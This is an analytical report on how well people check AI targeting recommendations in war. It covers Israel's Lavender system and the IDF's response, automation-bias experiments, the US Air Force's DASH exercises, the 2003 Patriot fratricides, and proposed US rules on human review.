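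Checks on buildings also seem to have become quicker. A source who worked in the military's targets division told +972 that staff followed a checklist, that "there is no time to delve deep into the target", and that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. The source did not say how long a check took or what was on the list, so this account is less specific than those of Lavender.

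### Lavender, from score to strike

In April 2024, +972 and Local Call published the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets. AI Incident Database's *Lavender* (2024), which reproduces the investigation, describes how engineers gave Lavender data on known militants, from which the software learned characteristics to look for in the rest of the population. Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza, a territory of 2.3 million people, from 1 to 100. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise a person's score, as could changing phones or addresses often.

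The army chose a threshold score and treated anyone above it as a suspected militant. At its peak, the list of suspects had about 37,000 names, or 1.6% of Gaza's population.

Before the war, Israel rarely set out to kill individuals in their homes, and when it did, they were senior figures. An officer had to cross-check the evidence that a man was a senior militant and find out where he lived and when he was at home. Intelligence staff could do that for a few dozen people. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided that every member of Hamas's armed wing, whatever his rank, was a target, but it didn't know who most of the junior members were.

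The officers said that Lavender was at first only an aid. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its results by hand and found that 90% were correct. The army then let officers adopt the lists without asking why the software had chosen a person or looking at the raw intelligence. For a suspected junior militant, they described the following steps:

1. Lavender gives a person a score above the threshold.
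2. An officer checks that the person is male, for example by listening to a recording of his voice.
3. Software links him to a family home, and a tracking program such as one called Where's Daddy? alerts an officer when he enters it.
4. Staff compare the number of civilians expected to die with the limit then in force, and choose a weapon, usually an unguided bomb.
5. Aircraft bomb the house, usually at night. On several occasions the man was no longer there, because nobody had checked again.

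B., a senior officer, said the check in the second step took about 20 seconds and that he did dozens a day. The armed groups were assumed to have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was considered a probable mistake. B. said he had "zero added value as a human" apart from stamping his approval.

He also described constant pressure from superiors to find more targets. On days when too few people were above the threshold, the army lowered it, and Lavender began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. Another officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

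### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF rejects this account. It told +972 and Local Call that no such kill list existed and that the software only assisted officers. UPI (2024) reported that IDF spokesman Nadav Shoshani publicly defended Lavender as a help in collecting and analysing information. The military gave its fullest answer in IDF (2024), a June 2024 statement last updated in October 2026. The statement rejects as "completely false" the claims that the systems select targets autonomously and that Israel uses them to strike in breach of international law.

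The IDF says Gospel combines separate data sets and suggests objects that may be linked to an armed group for an analyst to investigate. It describes Lavender as a database that organises existing intelligence about members of these groups. The IDF says it regularly updates and verifies the data, and that Lavender is "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It adds that neither system produces new intelligence or orders strikes.

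The IDF's rules require a trained and authorised analyst to identify every target. When Gospel suggests a building, the analyst must independently check the basis and validity of the suggestion, using the sources behind it and any other relevant information. The analyst must then decide whether the building contributes effectively to military action, which the law requires for it to be a target. A person can be targeted only if they are a member of an organised armed group or take a direct part in hostilities, and an entry in Lavender is not enough to establish either.

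An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the target. An operational commander decides whether to strike, after considering legal, humanitarian and operational advice. Each strike needs its own assessment of the military advantage and the expected civilian harm, and the IDF says its procedures forbid approving strikes by category. It argues that the software makes analysts better informed and errors less likely.

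An analyst who followed these rules could not clear a target in 20 seconds. However, the IDF has given no figures on how long its analysts took or how many suggestions they rejected. The officers say the army knowingly set aside the usual process for junior militants. The IDF denies this, so the two sides disagree about what the orders were as well as how well soldiers followed them.

The military was more cautious in a later reply to The New York Times. The newspaper had reported, based on interviews with three officers, that some units treated a man as a confirmed militant simply because Lavender listed him. IDF (2025) said that the military was unaware of such cases, that they would breach its protocols, and that the officers might not have known about later checks by commanders. It acknowledged that in some phases of the war officers had lacked the time or resources to use certain methods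 of estimating civilian casualties, but maintained that this was lawful because those methods were not feasible at the time.

### What the short check could catch

The officers' account of Lavender is the clearest reported case of human review becoming a formality. Accusations of rubber-stamping often rest only on how quickly people approve targets, but this account also covers what reviewers looked at, which errors the army knew about, and who decided that so little checking was enough.

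Checking that a target was male could not catch most of the known errors, because they involved men. Lavender sometimes marked police officers, relatives of militants, men with the same name as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. B. said that most of the mistakes arose when a militant gave his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man.

Lack of time doesn't fully explain why the check was so short. An officer who checks 60 people a day at 20 seconds each spends only 20 minutes a day on checks. In a ten-hour day, the officer could spend ten minutes on each person. B. may have had other work at the same stage, such as assessing expected civilian harm. But the Post reported that the army's target centre had about 300 soldiers early in the war. If all of them had worked ten hours a day on verification, they could have spent two hours checking each of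 the 37,000 people in about 25 days.

Checking each target closely would have caused the kind of delay the Israeli army had been trying to eliminate. Yossi Sariel, who then led Israel's signals intelligence unit, had written a book arguing that AI would remove the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. One officer told +972 that it was worth spending an analyst's time on a senior commander, but not on a junior militant.

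According to the officers, the army had measured the error rate, accepted it and stopped requiring reviewers to look at the evidence, which is not automation bias in the usual sense. One source said the army treated mistakes "statistically". The sample of several hundred was large enough to give a fair estimate of the software's overall accuracy, but a one-in-ten error rate does not help an officer decide whether the man in a particular house is a militant.

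The 10% figure is also uncertain. The Lieber Institute combines it with the total of 37,000 to suggest that Lavender may have misidentified thousands of civilians. Ten percent of 37,000 is 3,700, but the error rate would probably have risen when the army lowered the threshold. For example, if 10% of 20,000 people above the original threshold were misidentified, and 30% of another 17,000 added by a lower threshold, the full list would contain 7,100 errors, or 19%.

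The result also depends on what the sample measured, which the investigation describes in one place as accuracy about links to Hamas and in another as accuracy about membership of its armed wing. A police officer employed by the Hamas government would count as a correct identification under the looser definition and an error under the stricter one.

If the officers' account is accurate, the practice fell well short of the legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. The army had time to find out who was carrying the phone while it waited for these men to come home, and the Post reported that an analyst could see the information behind a prediction by double-clicking on it, so a better check was feasible in many cases. The officer who did not want to spend time on junior militants was explaining his priorities, and did not say that the check was impossible. Human Rights Watch (2024)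 found that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, and warned that they risk violations of the rule on distinguishing civilians from military targets. The IDF doesn't claim that a 20-second check would satisfy the law, and says its analysts have to do much more.

### How far later reporting supports the officers

The 20-second figure appears to come from B. alone. The claim that some officers checked only whether a target was male has wider support. The Washington Post, which interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, was told that at certain times this was the only confirmation required. Before the war, the army wanted two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, and it reduced this to one when the war began. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division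 had attacked people without confirming the prediction at all.

The Post also found that vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender could take from three minutes to five hours. The New York Times, which interviewed more than 100 soldiers and other sources, reported that only some units relied on a Lavender listing. This later reporting supports the claim that checks sometimes became a formality, but suggests that practice varied considerably between units and over time.

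The Post's investigation also raises doubts about approval by senior commanders. They received reports that did not distinguish the software's findings from those made by people. "Everything was treated as the same", a former senior official said. A commander who wanted to look more closely at the software's recommendations would not have known which they were.

It is unclear how long the army kept using the shortest checks. The six officers said the army approved the use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. One of them, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two, while another source put the largest expansion of the tracking list several weeks later. Yuval Abraham, who reported the story, has since said that checking whether the target was male was the only supervision for many months. Nobody has published how many of the 37,000 people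 the army attacked.

All six officers spoke anonymously. Describing military technology without permission is a crime in Israel, so their anonymity is not suspicious in itself, but it prevents outsiders from checking what they were in a position to know. In the +972 Magazine podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham said he wants at least three sources for a claim that rests only on testimony. Israel's military censor reviews such articles before publication and can remove passages, so readers may be missing details that would support or weaken the officers' account.

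Some of the officers' comments make their accounts more believable. B. also defended the system, saying that it had proved itself and that he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. An officer who defends a practice has less reason to invent its worst features. Still, *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the military's systems, although RUSI thinks the evidence suggests the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

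Reporting from 2025 added to the criticism but did not supply the missing records. An Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2025) found that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology had increased sharply after 7 October, and described faulty data as one way its AI systems can go wrong. In The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025), David Kovar, a specialist who has been a contractor for the US Defense Department, said that the Israelis "really weren't putting humans in the loop" to validate targets. His view is weaker evidence than the officers' testimony unless he had inside knowledge of the process.

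In August 2025, +972 Magazine reported on a classified Israeli database indicating that the army believed it had killed about 8,900 militants by that May. The magazine inferred that at least 83% of the dead in Gaza were civilians. The figure does not distinguish civilians killed because Lavender misidentified them as militants from those killed because they were near a correctly identified target.

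### What a longer check would not have changed

Much of the reported harm followed from decisions about how many civilian deaths to allow in each strike. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 for each junior militant. The New York Times reported a similar order, issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October, that let mid-ranking officers approve strikes endangering up to 20 civilians. In earlier operations the army had approved most strikes only if it expected no civilian deaths, though it had sometimes accepted up to five and, rarely, ten or more.

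The IDF denies giving officers general authority to endanger 20 people. It says such numbers determine how senior the approving commander must be, and that the commander must still judge whether each strike is proportionate.

In a hypothetical set of 100 strikes on family homes, each home holds ten civilians besides the man on the list. If ten of the listed men are not militants, the strikes kill 1,010 civilians. A perfect identity check would cancel those ten strikes and save 110 people, but the other 90 would still kill 900 civilians. A limit of five civilian deaths per strike would prevent all 100 strikes. B. said that when the army lowered the limit to five for a time, it became very difficult to attack because families were at home.

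The case of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior member of Islamic Jihad whose identity was not in dispute, shows the effect of policy. In 2014, Israeli forces phoned his neighbours and fired a small warning strike at the roof before destroying his house, and everyone got out. On 10 October 2023, they bombed a house he was visiting without warning, killing him and 20 members of his extended family. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* notes that The New York Times used the group's records of 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people to show the effect of the looser rules. Those records don't show whether the strikes hit the intended person.

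Command policy also shaped the checks. The decision to treat every junior militant as a target multiplied the number of people to verify, and the officers said a fixed limit on civilian deaths saved time because nobody had to weigh each case. Lavender made it practical to target junior militants by supplying names the army did not have. The software and the orders were therefore linked causes, but a commander could have kept Lavender and still insisted on a full check, a lower limit on civilian deaths, or strikes away from the family home.

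Some officers mentioned American pressure as a reason the mass strikes on junior militants ended, and E. said the army wanted to save its bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. The officers did not credit better verification with the change.

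## Tests of how well people check machine recommendations

Nobody has published how many wrong targets the Israeli officers' checks caught. Experiments can measure how often people catch wrong recommendations, because researchers decide in advance which ones are wrong and then count how many people accept them.

### Automation bias, lack of time and loss of skill

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of automation bias, or undue reliance on a machine. People make errors of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation, as when an analyst in the invented example of the building with the lorries accepts the label "depot" despite a photograph of patients at the door. They make errors of omission when they fail to act because the software gave no alert, as when an analyst never looks for a clinic because the search of the no-strike list raised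 no alarm. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when they have evidence that it is more reliable than they are.

Lack of time is a separate problem, because an analyst with ten seconds may distrust the label and still be unable to open the photograph. Loss of skill is another, because an analyst with both doubts and time may no longer know how to tell a clinic from a depot. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people who mostly watch a machine work are slower to notice when something is wrong and slower to take over. In the long run, they can also lose their basic proficiency.

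All three problems end with a person approving a wrong target, so the outcome alone doesn't show which one was to blame. Experts disagree even about the well-documented *Vincennes* shootdown. Crootof blamed automation bias because of the fighter icon, but Kahn and colleagues cite the case as algorithm aversion, saying that the system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft and the crew rejected its output. The two accounts may describe different outputs of the same system.

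### How many errors get past a check

The number of mistaken strikes depends on three quantities:

wrongful strikes = targets × share that is wrong × share of errors that checkers miss

In this example with invented figures, software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 2%, or 20, are wrong. Checkers who catch 90% of the errors let 2 through (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.10), while checkers who catch half let 10 through (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.50). The formula assumes that forces strike every target that passes.

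Better software reduces the share of targets that are wrong, but it can also make checkers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If only 0.5% of the 1,000 targets are wrong and the checkers miss half of those, 2.5 errors get through on average, slightly more than careful checkers let through with the worse software.

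The formula leaves out sound targets that checkers wrongly reject. The example has 980 sound targets, and a team that distrusted the software enough to reject 5% of them would lose 49. Commanders have a reason to care about those losses too, so a test of checking should count both kinds of mistake.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on AI advice in a military task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy.

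After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. They answered, then usually received a recommendation from a teammate, which the researchers described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers also varied whether the teammate had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the recommendation was right.

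People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident in it. A short introduction to AI might therefore make military analysts trust it more without making them better at judging it.

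However, these rates count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they measure how much the advice influenced people and not how often it misled them. Participants were also poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would have produced 2.5. Someone who is nearly guessing can reasonably follow an adviser who claims to have been tested. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

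### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the test to cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Of the 529 cadets they invited, 236 completed it, for bonus points worth 0.1% of a course. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. They focused on the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to identify it.

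When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched an estimated 8.3% of their answers to follow it, compared with 18.2% for the public. The estimates adjust for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and trust and background in AI. This is the best direct evidence that people with military training can resist a machine's wrong advice, and it weakens any claim that human review of AI advice must become a formality.

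The researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove that training explains the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets had some training in AI and were more cautious about it. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public leaned the other way. But the cadets took the test three years later than the public, after chatbots had become familiar, and no adjustment can correct for that. They were also much better at identifying aircraft, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public.

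Skill probably matters more in these results than the reported rates suggest, because only people who start with the right answer can switch to a wrong one. If both groups were as accurate in the easier rounds as they had been during practice, wrong advice led about one in ten of the cadets who started with the right answer to abandon it, compared with about one in three of the members of the public who did.

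The same assumption gives a rough estimate of how many of the machine's errors people would miss. For every 100 wrong recommendations, cadets would have made the same mistake unaided in about 23 cases, and the advice would have led them to make it in about 8 more. Automation bias therefore explains only about a quarter of the 31 missed errors. For the public, the total is about 66. Of the 20 wrong targets in the worked example, the cadets would miss about 6 and the public about 13. Identifying an aircraft from its outline is much easier than identifying what a building is for, so these numbers illustrate the calculation and don't predict how well a targeting staff would perform.

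The cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6% when they described it as still in testing, whether it was a person or an AI. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-judged trust, and it would be if the description were true. But the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other one. The experimental Air Force AI whose confidence score far exceeded its accuracy shows how trusting such descriptions could go wrong.

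The paper also reports algorithm aversion in about 45% of rounds in both groups, but this figure seems to include everyone who kept their answer after receiving correct advice, even those who had already answered correctly. It is therefore a poor measure of how often the cadets refused help they needed. Such refusals do occur in practice. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes a test several years ago by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

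### What time pressure adds

The aircraft experiment offers only weak evidence about time pressure. People changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both a shorter time limit and a completely hidden feature, and either could have caused the difference.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested time pressure more directly, in computational pathology, where software helps people assess images of tissue. Participants under time pressure did not show automation bias more often. This surprised the researchers, who suggest that the way they simulated the pressure may partly explain it. But the bias seemed to do more damage when it occurred. Participants moved their estimates further towards the software's, and their performance fell by more than time pressure alone would explain.

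In the same experiment, time pressure clearly hurt the performance of people who worked without AI, but the decline was less evident among those who had it. A hurried reviewer may do better on average with the software than without it, yet still do worse when the software is wrong. That trade-off is harder to accept in targeting because the software's errors can kill people who are not lawful targets. Reviewers must also approve or reject a target, rather than give an estimate they can partly adjust, so a small shift towards the software's answer could lead them to approve a doubtful target.

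### The Air Force's DASH exercises

The US Air Force ran three exercises in 2025, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), to find out how much AI could help officers plan during a battle. Software developers, most of them from industry, spent about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and weapons. The Air Force then compared the results with those of officers working without the tools.

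*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) covers the April exercise, in which officers decided what they could do about something they had detected, from attacking it to rescuing it. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (U.S. Department of War) covers the July exercise, which involved matching weapons to already identified targets. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) describes how American, Canadian and British officers drew up whole plans in September, such as a bomber's route with its refuelling and support.

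| Exercise | Speed | Number of options | Usable options | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | Decisions seven times faster with software | Three times as many valid solutions | Software errors on par with human errors | Henley |
| DASH 2, July | Software took under 10 seconds | 30 times as many as officers alone | Accuracy on par with officers; 70% valid in one case | U.S. Department of War |
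| DASH 3, September | Software took under a minute, officers about 19 minutes | No count given | 97% for the best software, 48% for officers | Henley |

In the April exercise, officers worked alone first and then used the software on similar scenarios, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The September comparison is between the best software and typical officers, and the service did not publish an average for all the tools. Even so, the speed advantage is too large for these details to fully explain.

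Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that ran the exercises, gave The War Zone a more cautious account of the July exercise. He said the software took about eight seconds to produce ten plans, while officers took 16 minutes to produce three. His ten-to-three ratio is far below the official thirtyfold increase, so the two figures probably measure different things. He also said the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, it might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a day when clouds would block the sensor's view.

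The software saves time overall only if people can find such mistakes quickly. An officer who spends one minute checking each of the ten plans finishes in just over ten minutes, which is faster than making three plans by hand. At two minutes each, the work takes more than 20 minutes and the software no longer saves time. The Department of War also reported that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Checking all 300 solutions for one problem at a minute each would take five hours.

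A commander who needs one way to attack a target can stop at the first good plan and does not have to check all 300. But forces may intend to strike every target on a list, so every target has to be checked. The DASH results are therefore encouraging for planning but provide little evidence about verification. The July software started from a target that somebody had already identified, so it could have produced a good plan for bombing a clinic that had been mistaken for a military target.

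The September figures are a good reason to rely on the software in planning. If its plans are usable 97% of the time and an officer's 48%, an officer who often overrides it will usually make things worse. But the test was easier than a real battle because the simulation did not fully include the weather, which caused the mistake General Claude described. Staff introduced events such as airfield closures by hand.

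Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the American officers, was sceptical of the tools at the start of the September exercise but came to trust them. She called some of their outputs "about 80% solutions" and used them as a starting point, which suggests that she still expected to correct them. The Air Force hasn't published how many unusable plans the officers noticed or how many they would have carried out, so it is impossible to tell whether the officers' growing trust was justified. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later two-week experiment in the series, which again concentrated on speeding up the kill chain.

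### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three aircrew. Patriot is an air defence system whose computer tracks and classifies objects in the sky. In automatic mode, it can fire unless a person stops it. It is closer to an autonomous weapon than Maven is, but official reviews of the shootdowns describe in unusual detail how people in combat dealt with a machine's error.

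#### The British Tornado

Early on 23 March, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

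The aircraft hadn't answered because its identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted query, which all coalition aircraft could answer. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio link through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace.

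The British inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence. It blamed, among other things, classification criteria that covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of the threat from Iraq. It also criticised training crews to react quickly, fire early and "trust the Patriot system". If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

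This was not a simple case of automation bias. The crew did check, and the aircraft's silence was consistent with the symbol on the screen. They had little evidence against the machine's answer and no time to look for more. Army policy also called for them to trust the machine. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction between bias and policy, arguing that if an organisation orders its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior leaders, not with the operator's bias.

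#### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so according to Hawley they kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Within days, electromagnetic interference created a false ballistic missile on the radar, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The officer meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile searched for a target that did not exist, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it.

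The second look nominally put a human in control, since the system could not fire until a person acted, but the officer either did not know or did not remember what that action would do. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considered that unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

#### What the American reviews concluded

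The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and probably stopped every one. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights through the same airspace. The Army had trained operators to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks, which was poorly suited to airspace with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

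A very low error rate can still produce a high share of wrong targets. The batteries shot down a friendly aircraft on about one flight in 20,500, yet by Hawley's count, two of their 11 engagements (18%) were against friendly aircraft. A targeting program that scans every building in a country could likewise classify almost all of them correctly and still produce a list with many wrong entries. The second quantity in the formula, the share that is wrong, therefore has to be calculated from the list of proposed targets, not from everything the software scanned.

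The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new displays, software and training. It also called for repairs to the identification equipment, which had already performed poorly in exercises. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications and added oversight of decisions to fire. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He had concluded from experience that a highly automated weapon operated by a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

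### What makes checks better

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to question an algorithm's output and verify it independently. Explanations from the software help less reliably, and can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, particularly among people who know little about AI.

The formula shows why a second check should be independent of the first. Suppose two checkers each miss half of the 20 wrong targets. If they use separate evidence and their mistakes are unrelated, the second catches half of the ten that the first missed, and five get through. If both read the same folder with the same false label, the second may miss the same ten. In the Tornado case, the British inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly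 aircraft. A bill in Congress would require evidence that did not come from AI.

Reviewers could also record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Participants in the aircraft experiments did this, though the researchers did not test whether it helped. Reviewers would have to do the work themselves each time, which would take more effort than looking at a recommendation first but might also preserve their skill.

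Staff could plant errors in real target lists as well as in exercises, if they removed any that reviewers missed before the list reached a pilot. If reviewers caught 20 of 40 planted errors, their estimated miss rate would be 50%, plus or minus about 15 percentage points. With 400 planted errors, the margin would shrink to about five points. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, since obvious fakes would make the reviewers look better than they are. Regular tests might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. Lyell and Coiera's findings make this effect plausible, but these experiments did not measure it.

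The same experiments also did not test requiring reviewers to give a reason for each approval. This requirement would probably help only if reviewers had to name evidence other than the recommendation. An officer who checked a Lavender entry only by listening for a man's voice could truthfully have written "voice confirmed as male" every time. Software that drafts justifications would weaken the requirement further, because reviewers could approve the drafted reason along with the target.

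More time helps when reviewers can use it to get new information. The Patriot crew would probably have seen the classification change if they had waited, but if a real missile had been coming, they might have died before then. Someone checking a fixed building as a target rarely faces that danger and can use the extra time to order a new photograph.

Training seems to help, although the evidence is indirect. Hawley recommends long, practical instruction that includes "tough cases" in which the system is wrong, so that crews learn when to trust it. He criticises the Army's earlier reliance on rote drills, because people who have practised only the standard procedure cope as badly as the software does when something unusual happens. He also objects that the Army moves operators to other jobs before they become proficient.

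### From volunteers to targeting staff

The cadets did better than the public, so experiments on ordinary volunteers may exaggerate how easily trained officers would follow bad advice. Experienced targeteers should also know their subject better than the cadets knew aircraft shapes after five practice rounds. Carelessness in the experiments could not kill anyone, so officers could be more cautious in a real strike.

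Other differences suggest that real checking could be worse than in the experiments. Half of the recommendations participants received were wrong, which gave them good reason to stay suspicious. An analyst whose software is right 98% of the time might approve dozens of sound targets before seeing a bad one. After the 2003 shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane described this problem for Patriot crews as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The aircraft test took the cadets about 12 minutes, too short for boredom or exhaustion to develop.

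The test also measured only errors of commission, so it couldn't show whether people would notice a danger the software failed to flag, such as a clinic missing from the no-strike list. Each participant worked alone, with no commander demanding more targets and no colleague who had already approved the answer. Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments with teams, and with sergeants and mid-career officers. An exercise could do both by giving a complete targeting cell a list with planted errors and a full day's workload, then repeating it with half the staff.

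## Existing and proposed rules on human checks

No published US rule specifies how long a person must spend on a proposed target, what evidence that person must look at, or how many errors a targeting staff may miss. Commanders have a general duty to take feasible precautions, whatever tools they use. The Pentagon's main policy on machines and the use of force, Directive 3000.09, is about weapons and was not written with target lists in mind. In 2026 members of Congress proposed several new rules that differ widely on what a human check should involve.

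### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, requires the armed services to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever they use force. The services must also test the weapons in realistic conditions and train people to use them. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons twice, before development and before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. Some weapons are exempt from review, such as operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or a ship against a sudden mass attack.

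The directive doesn't define "appropriate". The US government told UN talks in 2018 that the term was deliberately flexible because the right amount of judgement differs by weapon and situation. That is reasonable for a policy that has to cover both a ship's gun firing at incoming missiles and a drone looking for tanks, but an officer cannot tell from the directive whether 20 seconds is long enough to check a target. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in a June letter to both Armed Services committees that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress (ARI, 2026).

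The directive largely excludes software that only recommends targets because of how it classifies weapons. It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, uses much the same definitions. Under them, a semi-autonomous weapon may still point out possible targets to the operator and rank the selected ones.

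Maven is not a weapon, so it is neither kind. The missiles that hit the school in Minab flew to coordinates loaded in advance, which makes them semi-autonomous at most. Under the directive, the target counts as selected by people whether they studied the building for a month or accepted it from a list.

Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that President Trump signed a national security memorandum on 5 June ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. In January, Hegseth had told the department to make AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, which Liang takes as a sign that earlier restraints were under review. The 2023 text was still the latest version that summer. A rewrite could extend the directive to targeting software, or it could relax the rules for weapons and still leave the software out.

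### The 2027 defence bill

The House version of the 2027 NDAA would settle part of that question by extending the directive to AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. It lists operational planning, target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to attack. In the example of the building with the lorries, the directive would cover both the program that suggests the site is a depot and the one that picks a bomb.

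Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change". He said an ordinary planning staff has many people with different expertise who check one another. An AI system may consider the same factors, but it is almost impossible to see how it reached its answer. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, also wants Congress to oversee such systems, although he expects it to be hard to loosen restrictions promptly as the software improves.

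The House provision began in a subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee and later became section 1524. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) lists what the updated policy must address, including human responsibility, audit trails, testing, training, the ability to intervene, and different constraints for different categories of system. The Pentagon would decide what each of these means in practice. The president has already told it to rewrite the same document, so it could satisfy both orders with one text that it drafts itself. The provision would therefore ensure that targeting software has a policy, but that policy could be weak.

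The Senate committee's version is more specific. It covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons, and requires that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility". According to Just Security, that means being able to supervise, interrupt or stop the use of force, keep it within the law, and understand the weapon's operational context. Liang traces most of the committee's version to a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and substantial parts to one by Senator Mark Kelly.

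These powers to intervene are more useful for a drone in flight than for a target list. A commander who could have cancelled the strike on Minab at any moment would have had no reason to do so unless somebody told him that the record was out of date.

Other parts of the Senate text are more relevant to verification, and would require the Pentagon to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, train people to question and override an AI system's output, and store reports of failures and near misses. The near-miss reports could be especially informative because together they would show how often target lists are wrong. Without them, if a reviewer removed a clinic from the list the night before a strike, nobody outside the building would hear of it.

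An error like the one in Minab might not enter the repository, which is for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, because software that passes on a false label has worked as its designers intended. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to confirm that systems work in realistic conditions, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds.

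The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act on 10 June, five days after the House committee approved its own. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had only been through committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

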